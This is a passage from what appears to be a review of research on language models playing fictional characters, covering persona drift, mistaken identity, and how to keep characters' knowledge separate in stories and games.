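The setup probably contributes to the lack of endings. Under the acting prompt, the model may choose caution, waiting or de-escalation if the character genuinely would, and must "never add drama for its own sake". An author can add as much drama as the ending needs and arrange for the right person to turn up. GPT-5.6 Sol also runs the world in every replay. If it tends to settle the consequences of actions undramatically, the stories would become calmer regardless of which of the six models played the characters. Zhang and colleagues did not try another model for running the world.

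All 40 stories were also replayed from the start with GPT-5.5 and no personas or assigned motivations. None ended with a goal achieved, and 27 came to a standstill. With personas, GPT-5.5 also achieved no goals and 24 stories came to a standstill, but the stories were more eventful and scored about half a point higher on how close they came to settling the central tension.

### Describing a character and acting as one

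Zhang and colleagues interviewed the characters at five points in each replay about what they knew, how they felt about others and what they would do in various situations. They held the interviews in separate copies of the conversation so that the interviews couldn't affect the story. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 for every model and type of question.

Isolde Varne, the lady of the manor, got full marks for her traits at every interview in the Claude replay. Her persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so each time. But at a decision where the persona called for force, she chose a more cautious action, as the model did without her persona.

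Across all the characters, interview scores did not predict how often the persona changed a character's choices. The rank correlation between trait scores and the frequency of these changes ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing a character is separate from acting like that character.

That may be right, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. A gentle, sensible character who resembles the default can be played perfectly and still have an efficacy of zero, because the persona had nothing to change. Most interview scores were also close to the maximum, and some characters had only three decisions, both of which would hide a real relationship. A more informative test would be whether characters with higher scores stuck to their personas more often in decisions where the default did not fit.

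The interviews were also rather easy, because the persona was in the prompt and the model could look up the answers. Without personas, GPT-5.5 still averaged 79 on the same questions, apparently by working out who the character was from its memories and the story.

Other experiments find a similar gap. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a persona with an agreeable personality, and the models rated themselves as much more agreeable on questionnaires. But the persona had little or no consistent effect on how often they changed their answers to moral dilemmas to match a user's contrary opinion. A persona meant to increase self-control likewise raised self-reported self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game. However, these personas were lists of trait words, and even in people such traits only weakly predict a particular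 action, whereas the hospital chair's fear of blame was much more obviously relevant to whether to operate.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed agents on topics such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, then had them discuss the topic in pairs. Agents with similar views agreed more. But telling agents to take a firm stance raised agreement even between those with opposite views, and among these opposed pairs, the least open-minded agreed the most. Like the characters in the stalled stories, the agents seemed more accommodating than their stated positions implied. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

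A model may also understand a role's values, weigh them and reject them. In dilemmas that Lai and colleagues wrote, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose against the role after considering both sides in 69 per cent of cases, and without doing so in only 19 per cent.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's beliefs about a kind of person match what it does when it plays one. They used the Trust Game, in which a player has $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount triples before it reaches the stranger, who then decides how much to return.

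Researchers first asked the model how traits and circumstances such as openness, age and education affect trust, or how many dollars each kind of person would send. Then the model played 50 personas, and the researchers compared the order it had predicted with the order in the role-play. A rank correlation of 1 means that the orders are the same, and −1 means that they are reversed. The median correlation over nine attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Some attributes had so few categories that one swap could reverse the result. For US citizenship, for example, the correlation could only be 1 or −1.

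All three models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and Gemma 2) correctly predicted how more and less open personas would rank. But when they estimated dollar amounts, they predicted that openness would explain far more of the variation than it did. Their predictions of its share were off by about 55 percentage points, and estimates of this kind were generally too high.

In a longer version of the game, the models also had to predict their own moves as a particular persona. The partner always returned a fixed amount, so only the model's own behaviour was uncertain. The models predicted up to six rounds ahead, and in most cases their predictions got worse the further ahead they looked.

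Putting a model's stated beliefs into its prompt before it played made the two Llama models more consistent, with correlations rising from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller. For Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.40 to zero. When the researchers supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, the models mostly failed to follow them, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. Stating an unusual belief in the prompt may therefore not be enough to make a character act on it.

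These models date from 2024 and answer without a separate stage of reasoning. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that such a stage might help a model apply its beliefs. The newer models in the story worlds still showed a gap between what characters said and did, but their personas also came only from the prompt. Training may do more than prompting, as it did for the small models that Lai and colleagues fine-tuned on their dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such training would change how far a character goes in a story.

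## Does the agent remember who it is?

An agent that acts in character at one moment may not do so twenty turns later. It may abruptly speak as if it were its partner, which researchers call mistaken identity, or gradually sound less like its character, which is persona drift. Mistaken identity was common in the early LIGHT agents, and a version of it reappeared in much larger models. Drift still affects recent models, although some experiments seem to show that it doesn't.

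### "I am your thief!"

In one LIGHT conversation, a model plays a guest who meets a thief in a barn. The thief says he means no harm, and the guest answers, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the model misidentified itself, it gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" only 0.23.

The model had 2.7 billion parameters and received the same kinds of input as earlier LIGHT models. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with it and marked every line in which it mistook its identity. It made this mistake in 6.45 per cent of its lines, compared with 1.34 per cent for people playing LIGHT characters.

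A small error rate per line adds up. If q is the chance of a mistake in one line, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in n lines is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In LIGHT's recorded conversations, each player has about 6.5 lines. With q = 0.0645, the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of a mistake in a conversation, and the crowdworkers found one in 35.1 per cent of conversations. For people the figure was 5 per cent.

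The model still made mistakes when its input included the whole persona. It could originally read only the last 128 tokens, which may have cut off part of the persona. Shuster and colleagues extended this limit to 1,024 tokens, enough for every conversation in full. Mistakes became slightly more common, at 7.35 per cent of lines and 38.4 per cent of conversations, though the increase may be due to chance.

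### A network that guesses who is speaking

The researchers also trained a classifier to detect these mistakes. Given the scene, the earlier lines and a new line, it predicts which of 427 characters is speaking. An agent's role-playing accuracy is the share of its lines that the classifier attributes to the agent's own character. The best version identified human speakers correctly 89.3 per cent of the time.

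A second version of the classifier can predict who is speaking from an unfinished line. In one example, a sea witch is talking to a mermaid. After "Hey there", the classifier gives the sea witch a 55 per cent chance of being the speaker, which rises to 99.8 per cent once "Mermaid!" is added. If the line addresses the sea witch instead, the classifier switches its prediction to the mermaid.

The classifier can use clues like these to identify who is speaking, but not to judge how well the agent plays the character. Given the four previous lines, it did as well without the descriptions of the scene and characters (87.3 per cent) as with them (86.5). Role-playing accuracy therefore mainly measures whether an agent has confused itself with its partner. An agent playing a king would score well even with dull lines, as long as they could not be the queen's. People's own lines scored only about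 93 per cent, partly because any character could say some lines, such as "hello".

### Reminding the model of its part

The classifier can also help the agent while it plays. In re-ranking, the model generates several replies and the classifier picks the one most likely to come from the right character. This helped only a little, probably because the replies tend to be alike and may all contain the same mistake. A variant called PACER therefore also uses the classifier while writing each reply. Checking the ten most likely next tokens at every position would make writing 11.5 times slower, so PACER checks them at only about one position in twenty, and writing then takes 1.2 times as long as normal.

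Another method changes the network itself. As the model writes each word, it attends to its whole input and to what it has written so far. In one example the researchers examined, it gave almost no attention to the characters' names. They added a step in which the network attends again, this time only to the character's profile (the persona, both names and, in some versions, the setting). This step reuses existing weights, so the network does not grow. Attending twice worked slightly better than attending once, and a third time didn't help.

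These are the crowdworkers' results, with mistaken identity in per cent and engagingness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Lines with a mistake | Conversations with a mistake | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.45 | 35.1 | 4.04 |
| Longer input | 7.35 | 38.4 | 4.16 |
| Re-ranking | 5.56 | 34.7 | 4.14 |
| PACER | 4.27 | 33.7 | 3.96 |
| Repeated attention to profile | 4.82 | 28.4 | 4.18 |
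| Repeated attention, longer input | 4.00 | 23.8 | 4.34 |
| Repeated attention and re-ranking | 2.23 | 14.7 | 4.24 |
| Penalty on wrong-character words | 10.51 | 43.0 | 3.87 |
| Extra training to name the speaker | 10.00 | 49.0 | 4.21 |

The best combination made about two thirds fewer mistakes, but it still made them in nearly three times as many conversations as people did. By the classifier's measure, the original model also got much worse after the first couple of turns, while the version with repeated attention stayed close to the human level throughout.

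### Why penalising the wrong words failed

The last two methods in the table made matters worse. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right word. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of a wrong word w, by adding to the objective

log(1 − p(w))

When the model's draft sounded like its partner, the classifier identified the words responsible, and training penalised them. The model made mistakes in 7.13 per cent of lines when training penalised only the worst word, and in 10.51 per cent when it penalised all of them.

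Shuster and colleagues suspect that too many other words lead to the same mistake. In one conversation, a model playing a kitchen helper claims to be a poor hunter while talking to a hunter. If training makes "hunter" less likely, the helper can still speak as a hunter by complaining about the price of arrows. The classifier also rejects some good human lines, so the penalty presumably fell on some harmless words too.

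The other failed method trained the network to name the speaker as well as to write dialogue. The network picked the right character out of 427 about 87 per cent of the time, but when writing dialogue it still mistook its own identity in 49 per cent of conversations.

### A customer who talks like the hotel

Much larger models can make the same mistake when they talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent act for a customer and another for a hotel, a car dealer or a supplier. In one conversation from the paper, the customer's agent starts proposing room packages as though it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepts.

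Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of such mistakes varied widely by model. GPT-5 made them in 2 to 10 per cent of conversations, depending on the business, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64 to 73 per cent. The first mistake came at turn 7.6 on average. Models that reasoned before answering made mistakes only slightly less often than those that did not (32.8 against 37.7 per cent), and more reasoning made no further difference. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer did not solve the problem either. About 93 per cent of conversations still ended in a deal, so a designer who counted only completed deals would miss the problem.

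Most of the confused agents were playing customers. The researchers suggest that this is because training data favours the company's side of such conversations. The default-character view could also explain this, since a hotel clerk is more like a helpful assistant than a guest is. But two Llama 3.1 chat models, which are assistants too, made the mistake only about 10 per cent of the time, so a default character can't be the whole explanation.

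The most effective remedy was to make the agent state its role in a separate field of every reply, which lowered the rate to about 9 per cent. The researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude models, because the Gemini models, including the one with the highest rate, could not combine this format with the tools they needed.

### A hundred rounds with Gaston

Mistaken identity requires a partner whose identity the agent can take, but an agent can drift from its persona even while a user simply asks it questions. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in *Persistent Personas?* over more than 100 rounds of question and answer. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001*. The persona appeared only once, in the system message before the conversation.

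Each character had two kinds of conversation. In one, the user interviewed it about its childhood, favourite books and so on. In the other, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

Writing a new 100-round conversation for every test question would have cost too much. The researchers instead generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten points and put each of the resulting histories in front of the same test questions. For a conversation of 102 rounds, the cuts come after

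kᵢ = ⌊102i / 9⌋ rounds, for i = 0, 1, …, 9

or 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. Because the question and the persona stay the same, any consistent change in the answers comes from the history.

A judge model rated the characters' lines for knowledge, style and the absence of out-of-character remarks, and all three ratings fell. The ratings were significantly lower from round 7 onwards when users made requests, but only in the final rounds of the interviews. The characters also gave worse answers to test questions about their lives or expertise as the conversation history grew, with no significant difference between the two kinds of conversation.

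On a test of the Big Five traits, the characters' personalities moved away from their assigned personas and towards that of the same model with no persona. The characters used less of their typical language, such as Gaston's boasts about fighting, and more phrases such as "As an AI". With no prior conversation, the vampire Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds he refused. We would expect these changes if a default character lies behind every role.

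Requests might weaken a character faster than interview questions for at least two reasons, which the experiment can't separate. First, an interview question reminds the model of the character, and the answer adds to the description already in its context, while a request for a recipe does neither. Second, such a request calls for what the assistant usually does, and Lu and colleagues found that requests of this kind keep a model close to its default state. A few of the requests, such as "Who made you?", also invite the model to answer as an AI, and that answer then becomes part of the history.

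The difference remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so length alone does not explain it. Every conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's context window, so the persona stayed in the input throughout. Larger models lost less of their character than smaller ones, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the seven, lost some of it.

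### A narrator and a player who cheats

A game master has to remember a whole world as well as its own role. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* with 100 stories based on film synopses. Each story has a list of facts, a sequence of plot steps and a set of commitments, such as the player staying undercover until someone exposes them. The agent narrates, and another model plays one of the film's characters.

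This player sees only what the character could know, but it tries to disrupt the plot from within the story. It may accuse a suspect before there is any evidence, or try to jump to a later scene. In a story based on *Iron Man*, for example, the hero might use his gadgets to avoid the capture that the plot depends on.

After every reply, another model checks whether the narrator has contradicted an established fact (such as by letting someone walk through a locked door), broken a commitment (such as by revealing the villain too early), or ignored what the player just did. The narrator can block an action, but it has to acknowledge the attempt and explain the result. The run ends at the first confirmed failure, after 100 turns, or when the story has met all its goals.

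The last three columns of the table give the percentage of runs with each kind of failure, and a run can have more than one kind.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed (%) | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9 | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2 | 68 | 33 | 26 |
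| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1 | 65 | 47 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 66 | 54 | 11 |

GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, did best, with 42 per cent of its stories intact after 20 turns. But it got through less of the plot than DeepSeek-V3.2 did in half as many turns, so it had fewer chances to contradict itself.

The survival rate can fall even if the narrator does not get worse over time. If GPT-5.2 had the same chance of failing on every turn, a chance of only about 4 per cent would leave 42 per cent of stories intact after 20 turns, because 0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42. At that rate, the average run would last about 23 turns. GPT-5.2's runs lasted 33 on average, so its failures must have become less frequent, perhaps because the stories that survived were the easier ones. The benchmark shows mistakes accumulating, as in the LIGHT conversations,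 rather than drift.

GPT-4o-mini contradicted a fact in 56 per cent of runs with a cooperative player and 60 per cent with a hostile one, so the player's hostility is not the main problem. It did last longer with the cooperative player, at 46 turns instead of 22. Adding a memory system that summarises past events cut broken commitments from 26 to 4 per cent of runs, but the agent then ignored the player in 38 per cent of runs instead of 13, probably because the summaries left out details of what the player had done.

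### Drift within a short conversation

Drift can also appear in far fewer than 100 rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an earlier result in which *persona drift* was measurable within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found large drift in recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agent played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The conversation ran for 28 turns, half of them the student's. Four models that were not shown the persona repeatedly rated the latest part of the conversation on an ADHD symptom scale from 0 to 54, and the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

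The researchers then tried reminding the agent of its persona. A two-sentence reminder slowed the later decline by 22 to 27 per cent, and repeating the full persona slowed it by 35 to 38 per cent. Reminding the agent only when its score had dropped worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

Each reminder had a brief effect and stayed in the agent's input for only one reply. When the agent received the full persona three times, its score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the stretches that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over the others. But those other stretches include the early decline before any reminder.

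Tailored instructions slowed the decline by 87 per cent. A second model compared the agent's current ratings with its first ones and told the agent which symptoms to show more or less of. However, the instructions came from the same items that the judges used for scoring, so the agent was in effect being coached for the test.

A falling score may also reflect a change of topic rather than a forgotten role, because a simulated student can hardly show trouble with homework when nobody is talking about it. *Stable Personas* mentions this possibility, and Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for it in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*. They compared free nine-round conversations with scripted ones in which the partner kept asking about lectures, group work and homework. The script reduced drift by up to 97 per cent, so the models could still play the student when the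 topic called for it.

### Why the interviews stayed stable

The story-world characters of Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict these findings, since their interview scores showed no typical decline from the first interview to the last. But the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Length | Task | Where the persona is | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Over 100 rounds | Requests or an interview | Before the conversation | Ratings of lines and answers to test questions got worse |
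| Leins and colleagues, no reminders | 28 turns | Chat about school | Before the conversation | Observers' ratings fell |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, no script | 9 rounds | Chat about school | Before the conversation | Observers' ratings fell, self-reports stayed stable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Median of 18 rounds | Scenes in a story | In every prompt, after the history | Interview scores stayed stable |

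The stories' length is not a good explanation, because each round of a story contains several characters' actions and the students drifted in conversations no longer than the stories.

The choice of measure matters more, because Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found both stability and drift in the same conversations. The agent's answers to a questionnaire about its symptoms stayed stable, while observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms in what it said. A direct question identifies the relevant trait, and the model can look up the answer in its persona, as it could in the story-world interviews. The characters' behavior could therefore have drifted even though their interview scores were stable.

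However, answers to direct questions aren't always stable. In the 100-round conversations, answers to personality questions drifted towards the default. Those conversations were much longer, the models were older and mostly smaller, and the persona was as much as 110,000 tokens back. In the story worlds, the prompt gives the history first and then the complete persona, so the persona is always close to the point where the model starts writing.

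This placement probably helps, because repeated attention to the profile helped the LIGHT agents. But Zhang and colleagues compared a persona in every prompt with no persona, not with one stated only at the start. Without a persona, GPT-5.5's answers fitted the character less well as the story went on, so the story alone could not keep the character stable. In the school conversations, giving the full persona five times instead of three barely slowed the decline further, so repetition may help behaviour less than it helps interview answers.

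The task may also help the model stay in character. Story scenes keep returning to the character's relationships and goals, much as the school script kept returning to homework, and both give the model chances to show the character. Although the averages were stable, some characters did not meet the researchers' standard for keeping their persona, from 17 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 34 per cent with Qwen3.7-Plus.

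## Can one model keep several characters' knowledge apart?

An agent can keep its character's identity and still act on information the character doesn't have. When one model plays every character, the king may whisper to his queen that the crown is in the stables, and the servant, who didn't hear this, may then go there. The same can happen when a model plays only the servant, because game programs often give the model the full record of a scene, with notes on who could hear what.

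The policy formula gives a precise way to say what should happen instead. Take two histories, h and h′, that differ only in something character k has not perceived. The agent keeps the characters' knowledge apart if

π(a | pₖ, mₖ, c, h) = π(a | pₖ, mₖ, c, h′)

If the king whispers "cellar" instead of "stables", the servant should behave exactly as before.

### One writer for both sides

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral produce conversations between two characters with private goals. Sometimes a single model had access to both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation. At other times two agents took turns, each with access only to its own character's goals and secrets.

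In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and want to know whether they have one in common. When one model wrote both strangers, the shared friend's name came up 13 per cent of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39 per cent when separate agents played them. In one of the single-model scripts, a guest says he came to socialise and, speaking of friends, asks whether the other man knows Jacob, who is the friend they share.

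Bargaining over second-hand goods ended in a sale 94 per cent of the time when a single writer scripted both characters, and 30 per cent of the time with separate agents. The single writer's extra knowledge explains only part of this gap. Separate agents that could read each other's goals did about as well as the single writer at finding the mutual friend, but clearly worse at bargaining, so a single writer also seems to push both characters towards a deal. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the single writer's scripts and then had it play one character at a time, sales rose to 93 per cent. The trained model barely improved at finding mutual friends, because guessing a name early works only if one already knows the answer.

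### The glove in the church

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested models that play one character but receive the full scene. Psychologists use "the curse of knowledge" to mean the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

In one scene, Qwen3.5-9B plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in a coastal district. In the scene record, Alex says the glove is in the church, but his speech is marked as inaudible to Mira. When a companion asks her what she learned about the item and its location, Mira replies that she "heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", though he wasn't speaking to her directly.

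A second version of the scene is identical except that Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. In this version, Mira reports the broom and the stairwell. When asked in a separate call, out of character, whether Mira heard what Alex said, the model answered no for both versions.

The twin makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses. Each reply gets the score

D = I(own fact) − I(twin's fact)

where I is 1 if the reply names the object or the place from that version, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model ignores Alex but is fond of guessing churches. It names the church in 30 per cent of its replies to either version, and the stairwell in 10 per cent. Its average score is 30 − 10 = 20 points in the church version and 10 − 30 = −20 in the stairwell version, which cancel out. Only a model whose replies change with the hidden fact can score well above zero over the pair.

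Zhang built 480 scenes of this kind and ran them on 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Characters used what was said in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than the guessing baseline, and what was said out of their hearing 72 points more often. In one scene, a character says that he can't understand a word of what two people are saying, then adds that it was something about the parking lot. Ten of the 11 models correctly stated in at least 87 per cent of scenes that the character couldn't understand the language, but the leak was just as large in the scenes where models got this right.

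These two figures are not directly comparable, because the scene record marked unheard speech as inaudible, but for foreign speech it only listed the languages the character knew. Marking the foreign speech as not understood reduced the leak by 22 points, and stating plainly that the character does not speak the language reduced it by 33. Even then, the leak stayed between 39 and 69 points for six of the models.

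Mira's companion asks a rather leading question, since it assumes she learned something. The leak was largest, at 82 points, when companions asked what was said, but it was still 53 points when they asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when they asked what to do next.

In shorter scenes like Mira's, models leaked actions the character could not see (61 points) and private messages sent to someone else (72 points). Hidden knowledge also affected what characters did. When four of the models chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to favour one place made their characters 49 to 63 points more likely to search there. A guard played this way in a stealth game would tend to go straight to the thief's hiding place.

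### Good behaviour that depends on the layout

Most of the proprietary models did far better. The table gives the leak in percentage points above guessing, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, for comparison. The last two columns show the leak in Mira's shorter format, before and after Zhang replaced its system prompt, character description, record layout and question with those of the longer format.

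| Model | Unknown language, longer format | Unheard speech, longer format | Unheard speech, shorter format | Unheard speech, four features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
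| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

A model could get a perfect score here by having every character claim to know nothing. The proprietary models' characters, however, passed on about 99 per cent of what they were entitled to know.

The last two columns show why testing a game with a single prompt can mislead. The leak for Gemma-4-31B, one of the 11 smaller models, rose from zero to about 60 points when only the layout of the scene record changed, and to 96 points on a new set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the character description raised the leak from 9 to 68 points. Neither the layout nor the description changed what the character could hear.

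Zhang suggests that models leak because they have read so much fiction, in which readers often learn things that the characters miss. Models leaked when told to be the character (82 and 87 points) and nearly as much when told to write the character's line as the scene's author (76 and 81), which supports this explanation. These results also fit Shanahan and colleagues' account of a model continuing a text, but a helpful assistant that answers whatever it is asked would produce similar numbers.

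More reasoning before the reply cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak for unknown languages from 26 to 3 points, but on average it made no difference for the seven open-weight models Zhang tested this way.

### Showing the model only what the character sees

If the program has a record of what a character can perceive, it can leave the rest out of the model's input. Zhang calls this filtered input a character view. Events the character perceives stay in, and a hidden event is replaced with what an onlooker would notice, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Mira hears nothing, so her list of observations is empty, and she answers in both versions that the team hasn't shared its findings.

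Across the open-weight models, the character view reduced the average leak in the shorter scenes from 61 points to zero. This was inevitable, because a model can't repeat a fact it never received. The more useful finding is that characters kept everything they were allowed to know. With the character view, they mentioned the visible part of an event, such as Alex putting something away, in 100 per cent of replies. Deleting hidden events entirely also stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned the visible part in only 32 per cent of replies.

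Asking the model to do the filtering worked less well. One prompt had the model list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list. This cut leakage by about 65 per cent on average, but some models included the secret in the list. When the secret was spoken in a language the character did not know, GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91 per cent of its lists. When models rewrote the scene themselves, they also removed facts the character was allowed to know, and characters became 41 percentage points less likely to pass on private messages they had actually received.

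### Memories with a list of who may know them

The character view suits a short scene. A character from a novel has hundreds of pages of history, so the program usually searches a memory for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the whole cast shares that memory, the search may return a passage about events the character never witnessed.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, built a memory called ReverieMem to prevent this. It stores each character's own first-person summaries of the scenes they were in, along with a collection of facts in the form

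f = (s, p, o, κ, V)

The first three terms are a subject, a relation and an object, κ is the cause if the novel gives one, and V is the set of characters who can know the fact. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for example, Drebber goes to Euston Station. Stangerson knows this because he travels with Drebber, and Jefferson Hope because he follows them. A character can also know a fact because everyone in the story's world knows it, or because the character belongs to an organisation. Members of the Reform Club, for instance, know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there.

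When someone asks character c a question, the program finds relevant scenes in c's own summaries. The model uses these scenes to identify what other information it needs, and the program searches for it only among the facts with c in V. If the results don't support an answer, the prompt instructs the model to reply in c's voice that c doesn't know. A separate part of the memory supplies examples of how c talks in different moods.

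The test had 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels, and one option was always a refusal. In *Dracula*, Lucy writes in her private diary that she means to imitate Mina. Asked whom Lucy imitated, Dr Seward should decline to answer, because he hasn't read the diary. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if a system is bad at either recalling or refusing:

score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/recall + n₂/refusal)

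Here n₁ is the number of questions the character can answer (2,442) and n₂ the number it can't (1,944). These are the results, in per cent, with GPT-5-mini as the model throughout:

| Memory | Recall | Refusal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary search of the book | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, an earlier system | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
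| ReverieMem, ignoring V | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem, random V | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| ReverieMem, no scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |

Ordinary search retrieves the answer no matter which character is speaking, so characters almost never refuse. With the same stored facts, using V raised refusals from 50 to 81 per cent and recall from 55 to 68 per cent, presumably because the search returned fewer irrelevant facts.

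The comparison with earlier systems gives ReverieMem an advantage, however. Judgements about who can know each fact determine both what its search may return and which answers count as correct. Tang and colleagues checked these judgements against the novels, without independent annotators. The large gain therefore shows how much good labels help, but it is weaker evidence of how well a program could produce them during a live game, when nobody has time to check them.

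### What the model already knew

ReverieMem's characters still answered 19 per cent of the questions they should have refused. Some of these answers may be guesses. Others may come from GPT-5-mini's training, since the novels include famous ones such as *Dracula*, and filtering the prompt can't remove what the model has already learned.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak with 40 real and fictional characters. Shakespeare, for instance, should not know Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*. When asked directly whether he would know her, models usually answered no. When asked in a separate run who taught her to play, they often picked the orphanage custodian from a list that included "I cannot answer that question." GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway in 50 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 34 per cent. The prompt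 asked for "the correct answer" as well as the one the character would give, which may have encouraged some of these replies.

GPT-4o refused 81 per cent of questions about such people when it was first asked about the limit in the same conversation, up from 10 per cent when it wasn't. Han and colleagues caution that the model may just be staying consistent with its earlier "no", though that may be good enough for a game designer.

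### Moving the work into the program

One model can therefore play a whole cast without passing secrets between characters through its input, provided that each call contains only one character's view. The program must then keep the roles apart by recording who saw, heard and understood each event, and updating the record when the queen tells the servant about the stables. A mistake in this record either leaks a secret, which the model cannot detect, or makes a character forget something that happened in front of him. Text games like LIGHT already track who is in which room, but when a language model makes up the story as it goes, the program has to extract this information from prose.

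The simplest arrangement gives each character a private memory, but then a war council of ten officers produces ten nearly identical records. *Agentsensus* (Pan, 2026) instead keeps a single store in which every record lists its owners, the only characters who can recall it. When two characters record the same event, a language model judges whether the records match, and if they do, the program merges them and combines their lists of owners. In simulations of four story worlds, including *Hamlet*, this method added 22 to 44 per cent fewer records than the most compact alternative, with no clear change in the judged quality of the stories.

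Merging introduces its own errors. Of 147 merges that could be checked by hand, five had combined different events. A wrong merge is permanent and may leave one character remembering something that only another saw. The program also keeps the shorter of two matching records, so the emperor's order to Xiahou Yuan to ride out is recorded only as Xiahou Yuan riding out. The characters' models could have linked, revised or deleted memories themselves, but they never did, so the program did all of this work.

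Separate contexts also change the story. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a single storytelling agent with a version in which each program-controlled character had its own isolated agent to propose actions. With six leading models, isolated agents raised the score for meaningful developments by 14.6 points out of 100 but lowered the score for avoiding contradictions by 2.7 points. The share of planned steps that the stories completed also fell by 7.5 percentage points, because a failure in any agent could stop the story. The study did not measure whether knowledge leaked between characters. In both versions a single narrator wrote the final text, and with isolated agents it received every character's proposed action, so one character's secret could still appear in another's lines.

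## What remains of the old character after a switch?

Separate inputs keep the characters in a cast distinct, but a single agent may also have to switch characters partway through a conversation. When it switches from a thief to a king, its persona changes from p₁ to p₂, but the thief's lines remain in its history. If the agent then steals silver while playing the king, the old character may still be influencing its behavior.

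Measuring this takes a comparison. One could compare this king with a king whose history is empty, but a difference between them might come from the length of the conversation alone, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas weaken as conversations grow. It is better to compare him with a king whose history is equally long but neutral:

residue = B(p₂, h₁) − B(p₂, h₀)

B is a measure of behaviour, h₁ is the thief's history, and h₀ is a history in which the agent played no particular character. If the king steals on 8 per cent of turns after the thief's history and on 3 per cent after the neutral one, the residue is 5 percentage points. Few experiments include the neutral history, and most experiments that change a character measure what the agent says rather than what it does.

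### Reversing a personality

Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, reversed a model's personality in the middle of a conversation. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. A prompt first described someone high or low in one of the Big Five traits, and the model held one round of dialogue with that personality. The researchers then added a prompt for the opposite end of the same trait and gave the model a 44-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. These are some of the scores:

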